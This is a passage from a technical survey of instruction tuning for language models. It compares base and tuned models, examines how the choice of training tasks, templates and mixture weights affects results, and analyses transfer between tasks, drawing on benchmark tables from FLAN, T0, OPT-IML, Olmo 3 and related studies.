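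The remaining possible explanations are the prompts, the choice of tasks and the training settings. Varied prompts may have helped, although Wei and colleagues found that adding templates made almost no difference to FLAN. FLAN was tuned on about 246 million tokens (30,000 steps of 8,192), while Wang, Roberts and colleagues, using T0's settings, tuned on 13 billion, more than 50 times as many. They also found that *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, significantly improved the tuned models' zero-shot scores. Tuning FLAN's 8-billion-parameter model with T0's prompts, and separately with T0's training settings, would show which of these matters.

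Results from smaller models are mixed but do not suggest a general loss. In *Data-Efficiency with a Single GPU* (2022), instruction tuning on dialogue tasks gave small BART models, another encoder-decoder family, a modest benefit. *CLASS-IT* (2025) examined very small models pretrained on a deliberately limited amount of text. Instruction tuning helped somewhat when the models were then trained further on a specific task, but the benefit was less apparent in zero-shot tests, which mostly covered grammar and factual knowledge.

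How a developer trains a model may matter more than how many parameters it has. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025) compared tuned models with base models given solved examples in their prompts. The tuned Llama 3.2 1B was clearly better than its base model, but the gap was relatively small for EuroLLM 1.7B. The Llama models had also received preference training, which may explain the difference.

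### Base and tuned models in 2026

The most direct recent challenge to instruction tuning is *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026), which compares each of eight base models with the tuned version released by the same developer. The models have between 0.6 billion and a trillion parameters. Each model had 20 attempts at every question, and the question counted as solved if any attempt was right, a measure called *pass@20*.

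On GSM8K, the set of mathematical word problems, they asked for step-by-step reasoning and tested the models both without examples and with eight:

| Model | Zero-shot, base | Zero-shot, tuned | Eight examples, base | Eight examples, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| SmolLM-3B | 86.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 90.1 |
| Llama3-3B | 56.7 | 61.9 | 73.9 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.7 | 67.9 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
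| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 | 67.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 | 69.9 | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

In zero-shot testing, the base model led in seven of the eight pairs, often by about 30 points. With eight examples in the prompt, the base and tuned models each led in four pairs, and the gaps were mostly small. Munjal and colleagues conclude that tuned models depend on particular prompting patterns, while base models can already reason without them.

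The zero-shot scores, however, are a doubtful measure of reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the tuned Kimi-K2, with a trillion parameters, scored 17 points below the tuned Qwen3-0.6B. But it solved 94.2% of the much harder Math-500, so it has not lost the ability to solve GSM8K problems. It is more likely that the zero-shot prompt led the tuned models to give answers in a form that the scoring missed, and that the eight examples corrected this.

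On Math-500 itself, neither base nor instruction-tuned models consistently scored higher. Tuning helped some small models a great deal. By the standard grading program, SmolLM-3B gained 14 points and Llama3-3B rose from 29.0% to 67.2%. Among the largest models, DeepSeek-V3.1 gained 5.4 points and Kimi-K2 only 0.4.

Some of these differences depend on the grader. Answers to Math-500 are in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, so a program has to check whether two expressions mean the same thing. The base version of Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points higher than the tuned one with the standard grader, but 0.8 points higher with a second program, Math-Verify. For Kimi-K2, the choice of grader changed which version scored higher. When Munjal and colleagues checked answers by hand, they found that Math-Verify had marked a correct ¼ as wrong because the model used a different LaTeX command for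 the fraction. Both programs marked the answer "C" as wrong where the key had "(C)".

Munjal and colleagues also tested tuned models on Math-Perturb Hard, 279 problems altered so that a memorised solution method no longer works. Scores were much lower than on Math-500, falling from 94.2% to 76.3% for the tuned Kimi-K2 and from 59.8% to 22.2% for the tuned Llama3-70B. They take this as a sign that tuned models are brittle, but they give no scores for the base models, so it is unclear whether tuning caused the drop. The altered problems may simply be harder. The size of the drop also depends on the grader, as the tuned Qwen3-14B lost 38 points by the standard grader and 16 by Math-Verify.

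The last benchmark, MedCalc, has about 1,000 clinical calculations, such as working out a risk score from a patient's notes. Base models scored higher than their tuned versions in six of the eight pairs in zero-shot testing. Adding one solved example had brought base and tuned models level on GSM8K, but on MedCalc the base models then led in seven pairs. The base Kimi-K2 scored 89.4%, against 74.8% for the tuned version.

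The MedCalc results would be the strongest in favour of base models, because the domain is less familiar than school mathematics, but some of the published figures look wrong. The base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B, which come from different developers, have identical scores in six of the seven categories. The base Qwen3-0.6B with one example has the same score in every category as the base Qwen3-8B with no examples. These matches are very unlikely to be coincidences, so the comparisons for these models are unreliable until someone reruns them.

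### Twenty attempts and one attempt

The choice of pass@20 has a large effect on the comparison. If the attempts are independent, the expected score over a set of questions $Q$ with $k$ attempts each is

$$\text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left[1-(1-p_q)^k\right]$$

where $p_q$ is the probability that a single attempt at question $q$ is right. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of success on every attempt at every question. Its pass@20 is $1-0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. Now suppose a tuned model gives the same answer every time and is right on 60% of the questions. Its pass@20 is 60%, although it is six times as accurate on a single attempt. Someone who needs one answer would want the tuned model. The base model's 88% is useful only to someone who can check which of the 20 answers is right.

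Munjal and colleagues also generated the attempts differently for the two groups. For base models, they took the 20 most probable first tokens and continued from each, which forces the attempts to differ. For tuned models, they sampled at a *temperature* of 0.05. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at 0.05 a model almost always picks the most probable one, so the 20 attempts are often nearly the same and amount to little more than one.

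The answer formats also differed. The tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, a structured data format, while the base models wrote freely and a small language model picked out their answers. Munjal and colleagues wanted to know whether a base model with better sampling could catch up with a tuned one, and they leave a test with identical sampling to later work. Their results show that base models can often produce at least one right answer in 20 varied attempts, but not that instruction tuning makes models worse at mathematics.

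### Separating instruction tuning from later training

Even with identical sampling, the preference training and reinforcement learning that released models usually receive would confound the comparison. These later stages may account for some of the base models' advantage over many attempts. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) describes earlier work by Yue and colleagues, in which models trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers beat their base models when each had a few attempts but fell behind when each had tens or hundreds. Raising the trained models' temperature until their outputs were as varied as the base models' narrowed the gap but did not close it, so the sampling settings were only part of the cause.

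*The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares supervised training with reinforcement learning, using the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the same mathematics problems for both. It counts how many benchmark questions each trained model could solve within 256 attempts. Supervised training preserved or increased this number on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. On the Minerva benchmark, the reinforcement-learning model scored higher with one attempt (40.8% to 36.0%), but the supervised model scored higher with 256 (66.9% to 55.2%). This suggests that the narrowing in the range of questions a model can solve comes mainly from reinforcement learning, although the supervised training here used only mathematics, not a broad mixture of instructed tasks.

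A developer can also report scores after each stage, as in *EngGPT2* (2026):

| Stage | MMLU-Pro | MMLU-Redux | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before supervised tuning | 50.4 | 66.8 | 47 |
| After supervised tuning | 50.7 | 73.2 | 53 |
| After a further stage, APO | 57.3 | 75.5 | 70 |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, MMLU-Redux is a corrected one, and AIME is a mathematics competition. Supervised tuning hardly changed the MMLU-Pro score and raised the other two by about 6 points each, which on AIME is only about two of its 30 problems. Most of the total improvement on MMLU-Pro and AIME came from the later stage, so comparing only the first and last rows would greatly overstate the effect of instruction tuning. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tests knowledge of how characteristics are distributed in real populations. Tuned models equalled or beat their base models in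 every family, with losses on some individual tasks, but many of them had also received reinforcement learning, so the same caution applies.

*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape...* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of supervised tuning alone. Its main results cover ten base models with roughly 7 billion parameters, each tuned separately on 1,000 examples from each of ten datasets. Harada and colleagues tested the models zero-shot before and after tuning, on 12 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, factual knowledge, examinations and open-ended requests.

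The effect depended heavily on the data. Alpaca and UltraChat, two collections of general instructions and conversations, raised scores on most benchmarks. FLAN data lowered scores on most benchmarks, but not on Natural Questions, a question-answering set that the FLAN data includes. FLAN data again harmed models of around 8 billion parameters, but other instruction data helped the same models, so size alone cannot explain the harm. The FLAN data in this experiment may have lowered scores because it consisted largely of questions with short answers, while many of the benchmarks require worked solutions, programs or long replies.

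Harada and colleagues found that the best predictor of improvement was *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is according to the base model. Datasets with lower perplexity tended to produce larger gains, and perplexity predicted the gains better than similarity of subject between the training data and the benchmark. Subject still mattered in some cases, with mathematics data particularly helping on mathematics tests and programming data on programming tests. Some models gained from almost every dataset, while others gained very little from any.

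## How the mix of training tasks and templates changes the result

Harada and colleagues tuned each model on one dataset at a time. A developer building a broad mixture also has to decide how many tasks to include, how much of each to use and how to lay out the prompts. Longpre and colleagues tested several of these choices separately in 2023. They tuned the same base model, a T5 with 3 billion parameters, on the full Flan Collection and on versions that each left out one component. Current models score far higher, so the differences between the versions are more useful than the scores.

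### Removing one ingredient at a time

The model tuned on the full mixture scored 50.3% on MMLU in zero-shot testing. Removing one component at a time lowered the score to 41.7% without input inversion, 45.4% without balancing between sources, 47.3% without few-shot templates and 47.5% without examples whose target answers include reasoning steps. Scores on held-in tasks changed much less. The zero-shot average over eight of them was 73.8% for the full mixture and never fell below 71.2%, so a developer who tested only on training tasks might have concluded that none of the four components mattered much.

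The drop for input inversion, 8.6 points on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, is the largest and the hardest to explain. FLAN, T0's prompt collection and Super-NaturalInstructions already contained inverted tasks. Longpre and colleagues added inversions only for the dialogue, programming and reasoning data, at a rate of three for every ten ordinary examples. In an inverted example, the model might have to write the question that a given program solves, or reconstruct a conversation from its latest turn. In a separate test, leaving out all the dialogue data lowered the MMLU score by only 0.2 points, and leaving out all the programming data or all the reasoning data lowered it by 0.5. That test weighted the sources differently, and no repeated runs are reported for either test, so chance may account for part of the 8.6 points.

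Reasoning examples made the most difference when the test prompt asked for reasoning. Without them, the zero-shot score on BIG-Bench Hard with step-by-step prompts fell from 33.9% to 18.2%. A small amount may be enough. In *OPT-IML*, Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022) varied the share of reasoning data in the training mixture for the 30-billion-parameter version of OPT, Meta's family of decoder-only models. A share of 1% gave the best results overall, while 2% and 4% reduced the gains on MMLU and several other kinds of task. On two reasoning datasets absent from training, adding reasoning data raised the ROUGE-L overlap with reference answers from 12.2 to 31.6.

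Iyer and colleagues also tried adding ordinary pretraining text and dialogues to the training mix. Scores on held-out tasks improved as the share of pretraining text rose to about 10%, then declined. The final models used 5% pretraining text. Making dialogues just 0.5% of the mix lowered the zero-shot average from 46.0 to 44.8, mainly because the model became worse at giving answers in the required form.

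### Prompts with and without solved examples

Most earlier projects tuned their models for either zero-shot or few-shot prompts. The Flan Collection mixes both, and its few-shot templates contain two, three or five solved examples. Longpre and colleagues expected mixing them to involve a trade-off, especially in a small model, but making just 5% of the templates few-shot greatly improved zero-shot scores, and adding at least 10% zero-shot templates improved few-shot scores. The best share of few-shot templates lay anywhere between 10% and 90%, so the exact proportion was not critical.

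Training on few-shot templates improves few-shot performance because it exposes the model to prompts that contain solved examples. A model trained only on zero-shot templates saw no such prompts during tuning, and adding examples to the prompt lowered its MMLU score from 47.3% to 38.7%. When the model was trained on both zero-shot and few-shot templates, adding examples raised its score from 50.3% to 52.4%.

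It is less clear why few-shot templates help with zero-shot prompts, but they probably do so by making the training prompts more varied. A model trained on many layouts cannot depend on any one of them. Longpre and colleagues also varied the position of the instruction, the separators between examples and whether the prompt listed the answer options. They repeatedly saw improvements from this variety during development but did not run a dedicated experiment on it. On some benchmarks, however, training without few-shot templates raised the zero-shot score, from 26.2% to 27.6% on BIG-Bench Hard and from 35.8% to 38.9% on five sets of reasoning problems.

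Iyer and colleagues got the opposite result with OPT. They randomly varied the number of solved examples in each training prompt, leaving either 92.5% or 67.1% of prompts with none. When tested with five examples, these models averaged 51.6 and 53.8 respectively, compared with 56.0 for a model trained without solved examples. Zero-shot averages fell by about a point. The largest losses were on tasks where the model had to write an answer in a particular form. With 92.5% of training prompts lacking examples, the five-example score on word analogies fell from 55.9 to 36.5. On reasoning problems, the models tended to give short answers even when the examples in the prompt included reasoning. MMLU scores, which came from ranking the answer options, did not show these losses.

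Formatting may explain the difference. Iyer and colleagues put three line breaks between examples in every training prompt. They found that using another separator at test time significantly reduced the problem, so the models had apparently become too dependent on the line breaks. The Flan Collection varied its separators, which may be why few-shot templates helped there. But T5 and OPT also differ in architecture and pretraining, and no one has tested this explanation by training OPT with varied separators. T0's developers tested adding more wordings of an instruction, which is different from varying the layout.

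### How much of each source

A single dataset or a whole collection of datasets can dominate a training mixture. The usual way to prevent a single dataset from dominating is to put a cap $K$ on its sampling weight. Iyer and colleagues tried eight caps from 128 to 16,384, and one of a million, which is effectively no cap. Every real cap beat no cap on average, but caps of 4,096 or less gave very similar results. At a cap of 512, 97% of the datasets reach the limit, so the sampler draws almost equally from all of them. The exact cap therefore matters little as long as it limits the largest datasets.

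Limiting the number of examples taken from each dataset does not stop a collection with many datasets from dominating the mixture. Super-NaturalInstructions supplied 71% of the training examples in OPT's original mixture, T0's prompt collection 18% and FLAN only 5%. Iyer and colleagues settled on 25%, 45% and 20%, with the rest from smaller collections. This raised zero-shot scores on FLAN's held-out tasks from 79.2 to 88.8. The score on Super-NaturalInstructions' own held-out categories rose from 52.4 to 54.5, even though the collection's share fell by almost two-thirds. However, the five-shot reasoning score fell from 23.4 to 13.1. The mixture without the smaller collections had the worst average of the ten tested, although those collections had made up only about 6% of the original mixture.

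Longpre and colleagues weighted the Flan Collection's sources equally, then left out one at a time to see which mattered. MMLU fell from 47.3% to 45.7% without FLAN and to 44.7% without the T0 datasets that FLAN lacks. No other omission lowered it by more than half a point. They used these results to narrow the range of possible weights, then chose the final ones by judgement. It is uncertain how much balancing the sources helps. Removing it from the full recipe lowered MMLU by 4.9 points, but in this test the weighted mixture beat the equal one by only 0.8 points.

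### Comparing whole collections

Longpre and colleagues also tuned the same 3-billion-parameter T5 on earlier collections. P3, the Public Pool of Prompts, is the source of T0's training data. All scores are percentages:

| Collection | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, few-shot | BIG-Bench Hard, zero-shot | BIG-Bench Hard, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan Collection (2022 version) | 50.3 | 52.4 | 26.2 | 39.3 |
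| FLAN (2021) | 41.4 | 34.8 | 28.1 | 28.3 |
| P3 | 46.1 | 34.1 | 26.0 | 30.8 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 35.6 | 31.1 | 10.4 | 15.6 |

Every row uses the same base model, so differences in pretraining or architecture cannot explain the gaps. But the collections differ in their tasks, templates and sampling weights, and the comparison does not separate their effects. The Flan Collection includes most of the other three collections, so it has more tasks as well as different templates and sampling weights.

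Ablation tests suggest that much of the Flan Collection's lead over P3, one of the collections it includes, comes from how its data is mixed and formatted. On zero-shot MMLU, the Flan Collection did worse than P3 without balancing (45.4%) or without the added inversions, which swap inputs and outputs (41.7%). Without few-shot templates, its lead over P3 fell from 4.2 points to 1.2.

Super-NaturalInstructions has by far the most tasks of the three older collections but did worst. Its instructions have a very distinctive form, and T0 had done badly on its test tasks, probably because T0 was trained on prompts of a different form. The low scores may therefore reflect a mismatch in prompt style more than the value of the tasks.

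A comparison with OPT-IML is harder to interpret. Its 175-billion-parameter version scored 49.1% on MMLU zero-shot and 47.1% few-shot, below the 3-billion-parameter T5 model. Different tasks are unlikely to be the reason, since Longpre and colleagues estimate that 94% of OPT-IML's tasks are also in the Flan Collection, but the base models differ in almost every respect. Among the differences in tuning, Longpre and colleagues suspect that template variety and mixed prompts matter most. Task inversion may also contribute, because Iyer and colleagues deliberately removed templates that reversed a task.

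### How many tasks

Wei and colleagues tested how adding more kinds of training task affects FLAN. They held out inference, closed-book question answering and commonsense reasoning, and tuned the model on one to seven of the other groups, starting with the group that had the most datasets. The average score on the held-out tasks rose with each added group except sentiment analysis, which contributed very little, and was still rising at seven groups. Because they always added the groups in the same order, the test cannot show which group helped with which held-out task. It also cannot separate the benefit of a new kind of task from the benefit of more datasets.

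Longpre and colleagues, who went from 8 tasks up to 1,836, drew them at random but always included the held-in ones. Scores on held-in tasks peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, though larger models peaked later and lost less. A probable reason is that each additional task leaves a smaller share of the training for the others. On MMLU, scores rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of tasks:

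$$s(n)\approx a+b\log_2 n$$

where

- $s(n)$ is the held-out score after tuning on $n$ tasks;
- $a$ is the score the line would give for a single task;
- $b$ is the gain from each doubling of the number of tasks.

On such a curve, going from 918 tasks to 1,836 improves performance only as much as going from 8 to 16. Each gain of the same size requires adding twice as many tasks as the one before, which soon becomes impractical with hand-made datasets.

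Iyer and colleagues found a similar result when they tuned OPT on 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 tasks. As the number of tasks grew, scores rose on held-out tasks but stayed level on tasks from the training mixture. When they instead increased the number of task categories from 4 to 93, zero-shot scores on held-out tasks rose, while few-shot scores were mixed and tended to fall. Even the smallest mixture in that test was large, because the four largest categories contained 673 tasks. In all these curves, every task counts equally, but the choice of tasks may matter more than the number.

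### Academic tasks in current recipes

*Olmo 3* (2025) shows how little tuning now relies on older task collections such as FLAN. The Allen Institute for AI, which built the models, is one of the few developers that publish their full training data. The supervised tuning of Olmo 3 Instruct, the general chat model, used 2.15 million prompts, of which about 90,000 (4%) came from FLAN. More than three times as many came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, and most of the rest concerned mathematics, programming, logic puzzles, safety and the use of software tools. Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before answering, used 2.27 million prompts, a third of them mathematics problems and none from FLAN.

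To choose the mixture for Olmo 3 Instruct, the developers started with 100,000 examples and added up to 100,000 more from one category at a time. They ran these tests on the older OLMo 2. The table gives some of the results, with the average taken over eight benchmarks:

| Data added | Average | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 29.5 | 30.1 | 23.2 | 61.7 | 5.8 |
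| FLAN | 30.3 | 35.0 | 34.7 | 21.3 | 60.3 | 5.8 |
| Precise instructions | 30.7 | 24.7 | 42.2 | 14.6 | 74.1 | 5.5 |
| Mathematics | 29.3 | 23.9 | 39.7 | 18.3 | 54.0 | 5.4 |
| WildChat | 30.9 | 30.7 | 32.2 | 23.2 | 59.7 | 19.2 |

HumanEval tests programming, IFEval tests exact requirements such as word limits, and AlpacaEval has a judge model compare open-ended replies. FLAN raised the average more than any other category except WildChat and precise instructions. It helped most on BIG-Bench Hard but did not improve open-ended replies. Harada and colleagues found that FLAN data alone lowered most scores. The two results are compatible if the other data in a broad mixture preserves the longer answers that FLAN lacks. Each addition could also double the amount of training data, so some of the gains may come from quantity. More data did not always help, though, since adding safety data reduced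 the average to 27.0.

Olmo 3's developers automated part of the search for a good pretraining mixture. They trained many models with only 30 million parameters on different proportions of the data sources, fitted equations that predict performance on each task from those proportions, and looked for the mixture with the best predicted average. They still used judgement in later stages. For the preference data, they drew up nine mixtures based on experience and tests of single categories, and found that their hand-made mixtures beat near-uniform sampling.

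The order of training can matter too. Starting Olmo 3 Instruct's tuning from the supervised-tuned version of the Think model raised an average over ten benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8. In *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026), putting one of two data sources at the end of training raised a target score by 7.75 points over the usual shuffled order, but the size of such effects was hard to predict.

### Instruction data in pretraining

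Far more FLAN data goes into an earlier stage of Olmo 3's training called *midtraining*, a late part of pretraining in which a model trains on a smaller amount of selected data. This stage used 100 billion tokens, including 5 billion from FLAN and 1.1 billion from newer instruction data. The FLAN portion is about 20 times as many tokens as Wei and colleagues used to tune the original FLAN model. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for working out which texts a model has trained on, lists 17 billion tokens of FLAN in the midtraining data for the earlier model OLMo 2.

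The developers chose this data using small trials. They typically trained on 5 billion tokens from a candidate source and 5 billion from the web, then compared the result with training on 10 billion tokens from the web alone. They included FLAN because it improved question answering. They then tested whole mixtures in full-length training runs. Removing both the instruction data and the written-out reasoning, while keeping the total number of tokens the same, lowered the average over the base-model benchmarks from 50.7 to 48.8. Mathematics fell most, from 48.7 to 43.1. Because both kinds of data were removed together, the test does not show how much of the drop came from each.

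It also used a version of the mixture from which the developers had not yet removed benchmark questions, and FLAN was among the sources that contained the most. FLAN consists of templates filled from public datasets, and it included some complete validation or test sets. When the developers compared the final mixture with and without such material, removing it substantially lowered scores on two reading-comprehension sets, DROP and SQuAD. Some of that drop may reflect the loss of legitimate practice, since the developers also removed training examples from the same datasets. Contamination did not always raise scores, since the data contained all of GSM8K and the model did better on it after the removal.

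Chat models use special markers to show where each turn of a conversation begins and ends. *Olmo 3* reports a midtraining trial in which leaving these markers in the instruction data lowered the GSM8K score from 49.4% to zero, because the model wrote the markers into its output and the scoring program could not read the answers. Replacing the markers with ordinary text gave a score of 46.0%. The developers also removed the chat template and separated the messages with blank lines.

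NVIDIA similarly includes synthetic data in the style of supervised tuning in its pretraining corpora. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) all divide this data into general, scientific and programming material. All three models train first on a varied mixture and then on one that favours high-quality sources, switching after 94%, 80% and about 75% of training respectively. *FineInstructions* (2026) goes further by converting pretraining documents into instructions and answers, then using the resulting 23 billion and 300 billion tokens to pretrain models with 1.8 billion parameters from scratch.

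According to *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025), Cheng and colleagues added short questions and answers to pretraining and found that the model kept an advantage after instruction tuning. They did not test whether that advantage survives extensive tuning on reasoning followed by reinforcement learning, which is how many current models are trained. Early instruction data could therefore still be giving a model only a head start that this later training would have supplied anyway.

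The clearest measurement of what instruction data does to a base model's scores comes from *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026). Its developers took one partly trained model with 1.9 billion parameters and finished its pretraining twice, once on natural text alone and once with 7% instruction data:

| Benchmark | Natural text only | With 7% instruction data |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.8 | 51.2 |
| ARC, challenge set | 42.8 | 59.6 |
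| GSM8K | 12.8 | 28.9 |
| HumanEval | 12.2 | 18.3 |
| HellaSwag | 63.2 | 57.8 |

The developers point out that the gains are large enough to change the order of models on a leaderboard, and they released models with and without instruction data so that others could take this into account. The HellaSwag score fell, as it had slightly for FLAN. Instruction data does not always lower this score, since the released model with it scored 80.7 and the one without it scored 62.6.

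If a base model has already been trained on instruction data, comparing it with its tuned version measures only what the last stages of training added, and so understates the total effect of instruction data. This problem affects comparisons of recent models, such as those by Munjal and colleagues, much more than the experiments with FLAN and T0, whose base models had no such earlier training.

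## Transfer between tasks, helpful and harmful

*Transfer* is the change in one task's score that results from training on another. The score can rise, stay the same or fall (*negative transfer*), and task A may affect task B differently than B affects A. An average over a whole training mixture can hide both negative transfer and differences between the two directions.

### Two measures of transfer

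People often confuse two measures of transfer. One is how much better a model does on a new task from the prompt alone. The other is how much better it does after further training on that task. A single formula covers both:

$$T_n(A\to B)=s_B(\theta_A,n)-s_B(\theta_0,n)$$

where

- $\theta_0$ is the starting model, and $\theta_A$ is the same model after training on A;
- $n$ is the number of examples of B on which researchers then train each model;
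- $s_B(\theta,n)$ is the model's score on B after that further training.

The formula compares the two models' scores from the prompt alone when $n=0$, and how well their weights have adapted to B when $n$ is larger.

The two measures can have opposite signs. Suppose a base model scores 20 on a new task from the prompt alone, and instruction tuning raises this to 45, so $T_0$ is +25. After training on 40 examples, the base model might reach 60 and the tuned model only 55, so $T_{40}$ is −5. The tuned model would then be better for someone who only writes prompts, but the base model would be a better starting point for someone with 40 labelled examples.

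### Measuring pairs of tasks

Kim, Asai and colleagues (2023), in *TASKWEB*, measured transfer between 22 English tasks. They trained a model on the whole dataset of a source task and then on 1,000 examples of a target task. They compared it with another copy of the original model trained only on the same 1,000 examples, so $n$ in the formula above is 1,000. They did this for almost every ordered pair of tasks, with eight random seeds and seven combinations of model and training method, for a total of about 25,000 transfers. The models were small, with at most 770 million parameters.

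Some results were expected. Training on CosmosQA helped with SocialIQA, and both are sets of multiple-choice commonsense questions. Training on QQP, a paraphrase dataset, made models worse at CosmosQA. But training on SocialIQA also helped with RTE, an inference dataset, although the two tasks have little obvious in common.

Whether task A helped or harmed task B was a poor guide to whether B helped or harmed A. Of 210 pairs of tasks, only 97 had effects with the same sign in both directions, slightly fewer than the 105 expected by chance. Noise can flip the sign of an effect close to zero, so opposite effects are probably less common than this count suggests. Helpful transfer was more predictable across chains of tasks. If A clearly helped B and B clearly helped C, then A usually helped C too. The probability of this rose from 88% to 97% as Kim and colleagues required stronger effects in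 the two links.

They then used the pairwise scores to choose training tasks for a 3-billion-parameter T5. For each of 11 target tasks, they trained the model on 2,000 examples from each of several source tasks and tested it zero-shot on the target. Training on the five best sources gave an average of 60.9%, compared with 58.2% for all 21 sources, even though the larger mixture had more than four times as many examples. Training on the five worst sources gave 46.3%.

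The evidence that choosing good sources helps is weaker than the evidence that choosing bad ones hurts. About three-fifths of the good sources' 2.7-point lead over the full mixture comes from a single target, the pronoun test WSC, and the full mixture did better on several others. Still, the experiment connects the two measures of transfer, because scores that describe adaptation after 1,000 target examples also helped predict how well a model would do with no target examples.

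More recent models show smaller effects. *Donors and Recipients* (Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues, 2025) studied nine instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model on one benchmark in one language, then tested it, without further training, on four benchmarks in 11 languages. They used *LoRA*, which freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them.

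Training on one benchmark raised scores on other benchmarks in the same language by 0.81 points on average. The median change was only 0.17 points, so a minority of large gains accounts for much of the average, and scores fell by at least a point in 11.4% of cases. The effect again depended on which benchmark was used for training and which for testing. Training on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, helped other benchmarks the most, but TruthfulQA scores were also the most easily harmed by other training. Scores on Global-MMLU, a knowledge test, rose substantially after training on other benchmarks, but training on Global-MMLU had almost no effect on scores elsewhere.

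Similarity between tasks is a limited way to predict transfer without running experiments. A similarity score is the same in both directions, so it cannot represent transfer that helps in one direction and harms in the other. *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025) reports that similarity between source and target often fails to explain the results, and that less obvious properties of the source data, including answer length and label imbalance, had strong effects.

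That finding points to a weakness in all these studies. Each source task is a separate dataset, with its own subject matter, answer style and quality. If training on CosmosQA improves performance on a target task, the reason may be its type of question or just its texts.

### A transfer map from one set of papers

The experiments in Siboni and Rostami's *A helps B while B hurts A* reduce this problem by generating every task from the same texts. The texts are 110 scientific papers on motor control and its disorders, with the 88 oldest for training and the 22 newest for testing. A language model, GPT-5-mini, turned passages from them into eight types of task:

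- filling in a blank;
- multiple choice with one right answer;
- multiple choice with several right answers;
- matching terms to definitions;
- writing definitions;
- explaining causes;
- answering multi-hop questions, which require two pieces of evidence;
- criticising a study's methods.

Every training run used 6,000 examples, split equally among the chosen source tasks, so adding a task left fewer examples for each of the others. The target task was never among the sources, and the test used the prompt alone ($n=0$). The study included 751 runs on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 24 billion. Their developers had already instruction-tuned all six models and trained them further, so the experiment is about adapting a finished model to a specialist subject.

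Siboni and Rostami describe the results with an additive formula:

$$y_T(M)=\mu_T+\sum_{S}\beta_{S\to T}\,z_S+\varepsilon$$

where

- $y_T(M)$ is the accuracy on target task $T$ after training on the set of source tasks $M$;
- $\mu_T$ is a constant for that target;
- $z_S$ is 1 if source task $S$ is in the mixture and 0 if it is not;
- $\beta_{S\to T}$ is the predicted change in accuracy from adding $S$ without increasing the total number of examples;
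- $\varepsilon$ is the part of the result that the formula does not explain.

The *transfer map* is the full set of these effects, one for each source and target. To make targets comparable, the researchers subtract the average effect for each target. An entry of +5 then means that accuracy would be 5 points higher if this source replaced an average one. These are some of the entries for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3:

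| Tasks A and B | Effect of A on B | Effect of B on A |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and multi-hop questions | +5.3 | −1.2 |
| Critiques and causal explanations | −2.4 | +3.1 |
| Causal explanations and multi-hop questions | +2.6 | +10.7 |
| Critiques and multi-hop questions | −9.7 | −3.9 |

Training on definitions helps the model with multi-hop questions, but adding multi-hop questions lowers its accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points, even without subtracting the effect of an average source.

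Critiques are the most harmful source task. Training on them in place of an average source lowers accuracy on multi-hop questions by 9 to 12 points for every Qwen3 size and for Mistral. A direct comparison that doesn't use the formula shows a similar drop. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 answered 32.1% of multi-hop questions correctly after training on the other six source tasks, but only 22.0% when the mixture also included critiques and the total number of examples stayed the same.

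Transfer between two tasks rarely helps in one direction and harms in the other. In the Qwen3 map, the estimates for the two directions have opposite signs in 10 of the 28 pairs, but both effects are distinguishable from zero in only 3 of them. For Mistral, the numbers are 15 and 4. Differences in size are much more common, with one direction reliably stronger than the other in about half the pairs. If the same holds for the older pairwise results, many of the sign changes that Kim and colleagues counted were probably noise around weak effects.

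### What a benefit from more tasks can hide

Scores on held-out tasks tend to rise as developers add training tasks, which seems to justify including every task available. Siboni and Rostami prove that this does not follow. Suppose a model scores 20% on a target without any of three source tasks. Adding the first task raises the score by 6 points, adding the second raises it by 4, and adding the third lowers it by 4. These are the scores for every possible mixture:

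| Number of source tasks | Scores (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 26, 24, 16 | 22 |
| Two | 30, 22, 20 | 24 |
| Three | 26 | 26 |

The average rises by 2 points with each extra task, which is the mean of +6, +4 and −4. A developer who saw only the last column would include all three tasks and score 26%, whereas dropping the third task would give 30%.

One might still suspect that variety itself helps, apart from what each task contributes. Scores like these cannot settle the matter. Suppose the three effects were really +4, +2 and −6, with a bonus of 2 points for every task in the mixture. Every score in the table would be the same. In general, the number of tasks in a mixture is $d=\sum_S z_S$, so a bonus of $\gamma$ for each task has the same result as adding $\gamma$ to every source's own effect:

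$$\gamma d+\sum_S\beta_S z_S=\sum_S(\gamma+\beta_S)\,z_S$$

The predictions depend only on the sums $\gamma+\beta_S$, so subtracting any amount from the bonus $\gamma$ and adding it to each separate effect $\beta_S$ leaves every predicted score unchanged. Saying that more tasks help is therefore equivalent to saying that the average task helps.

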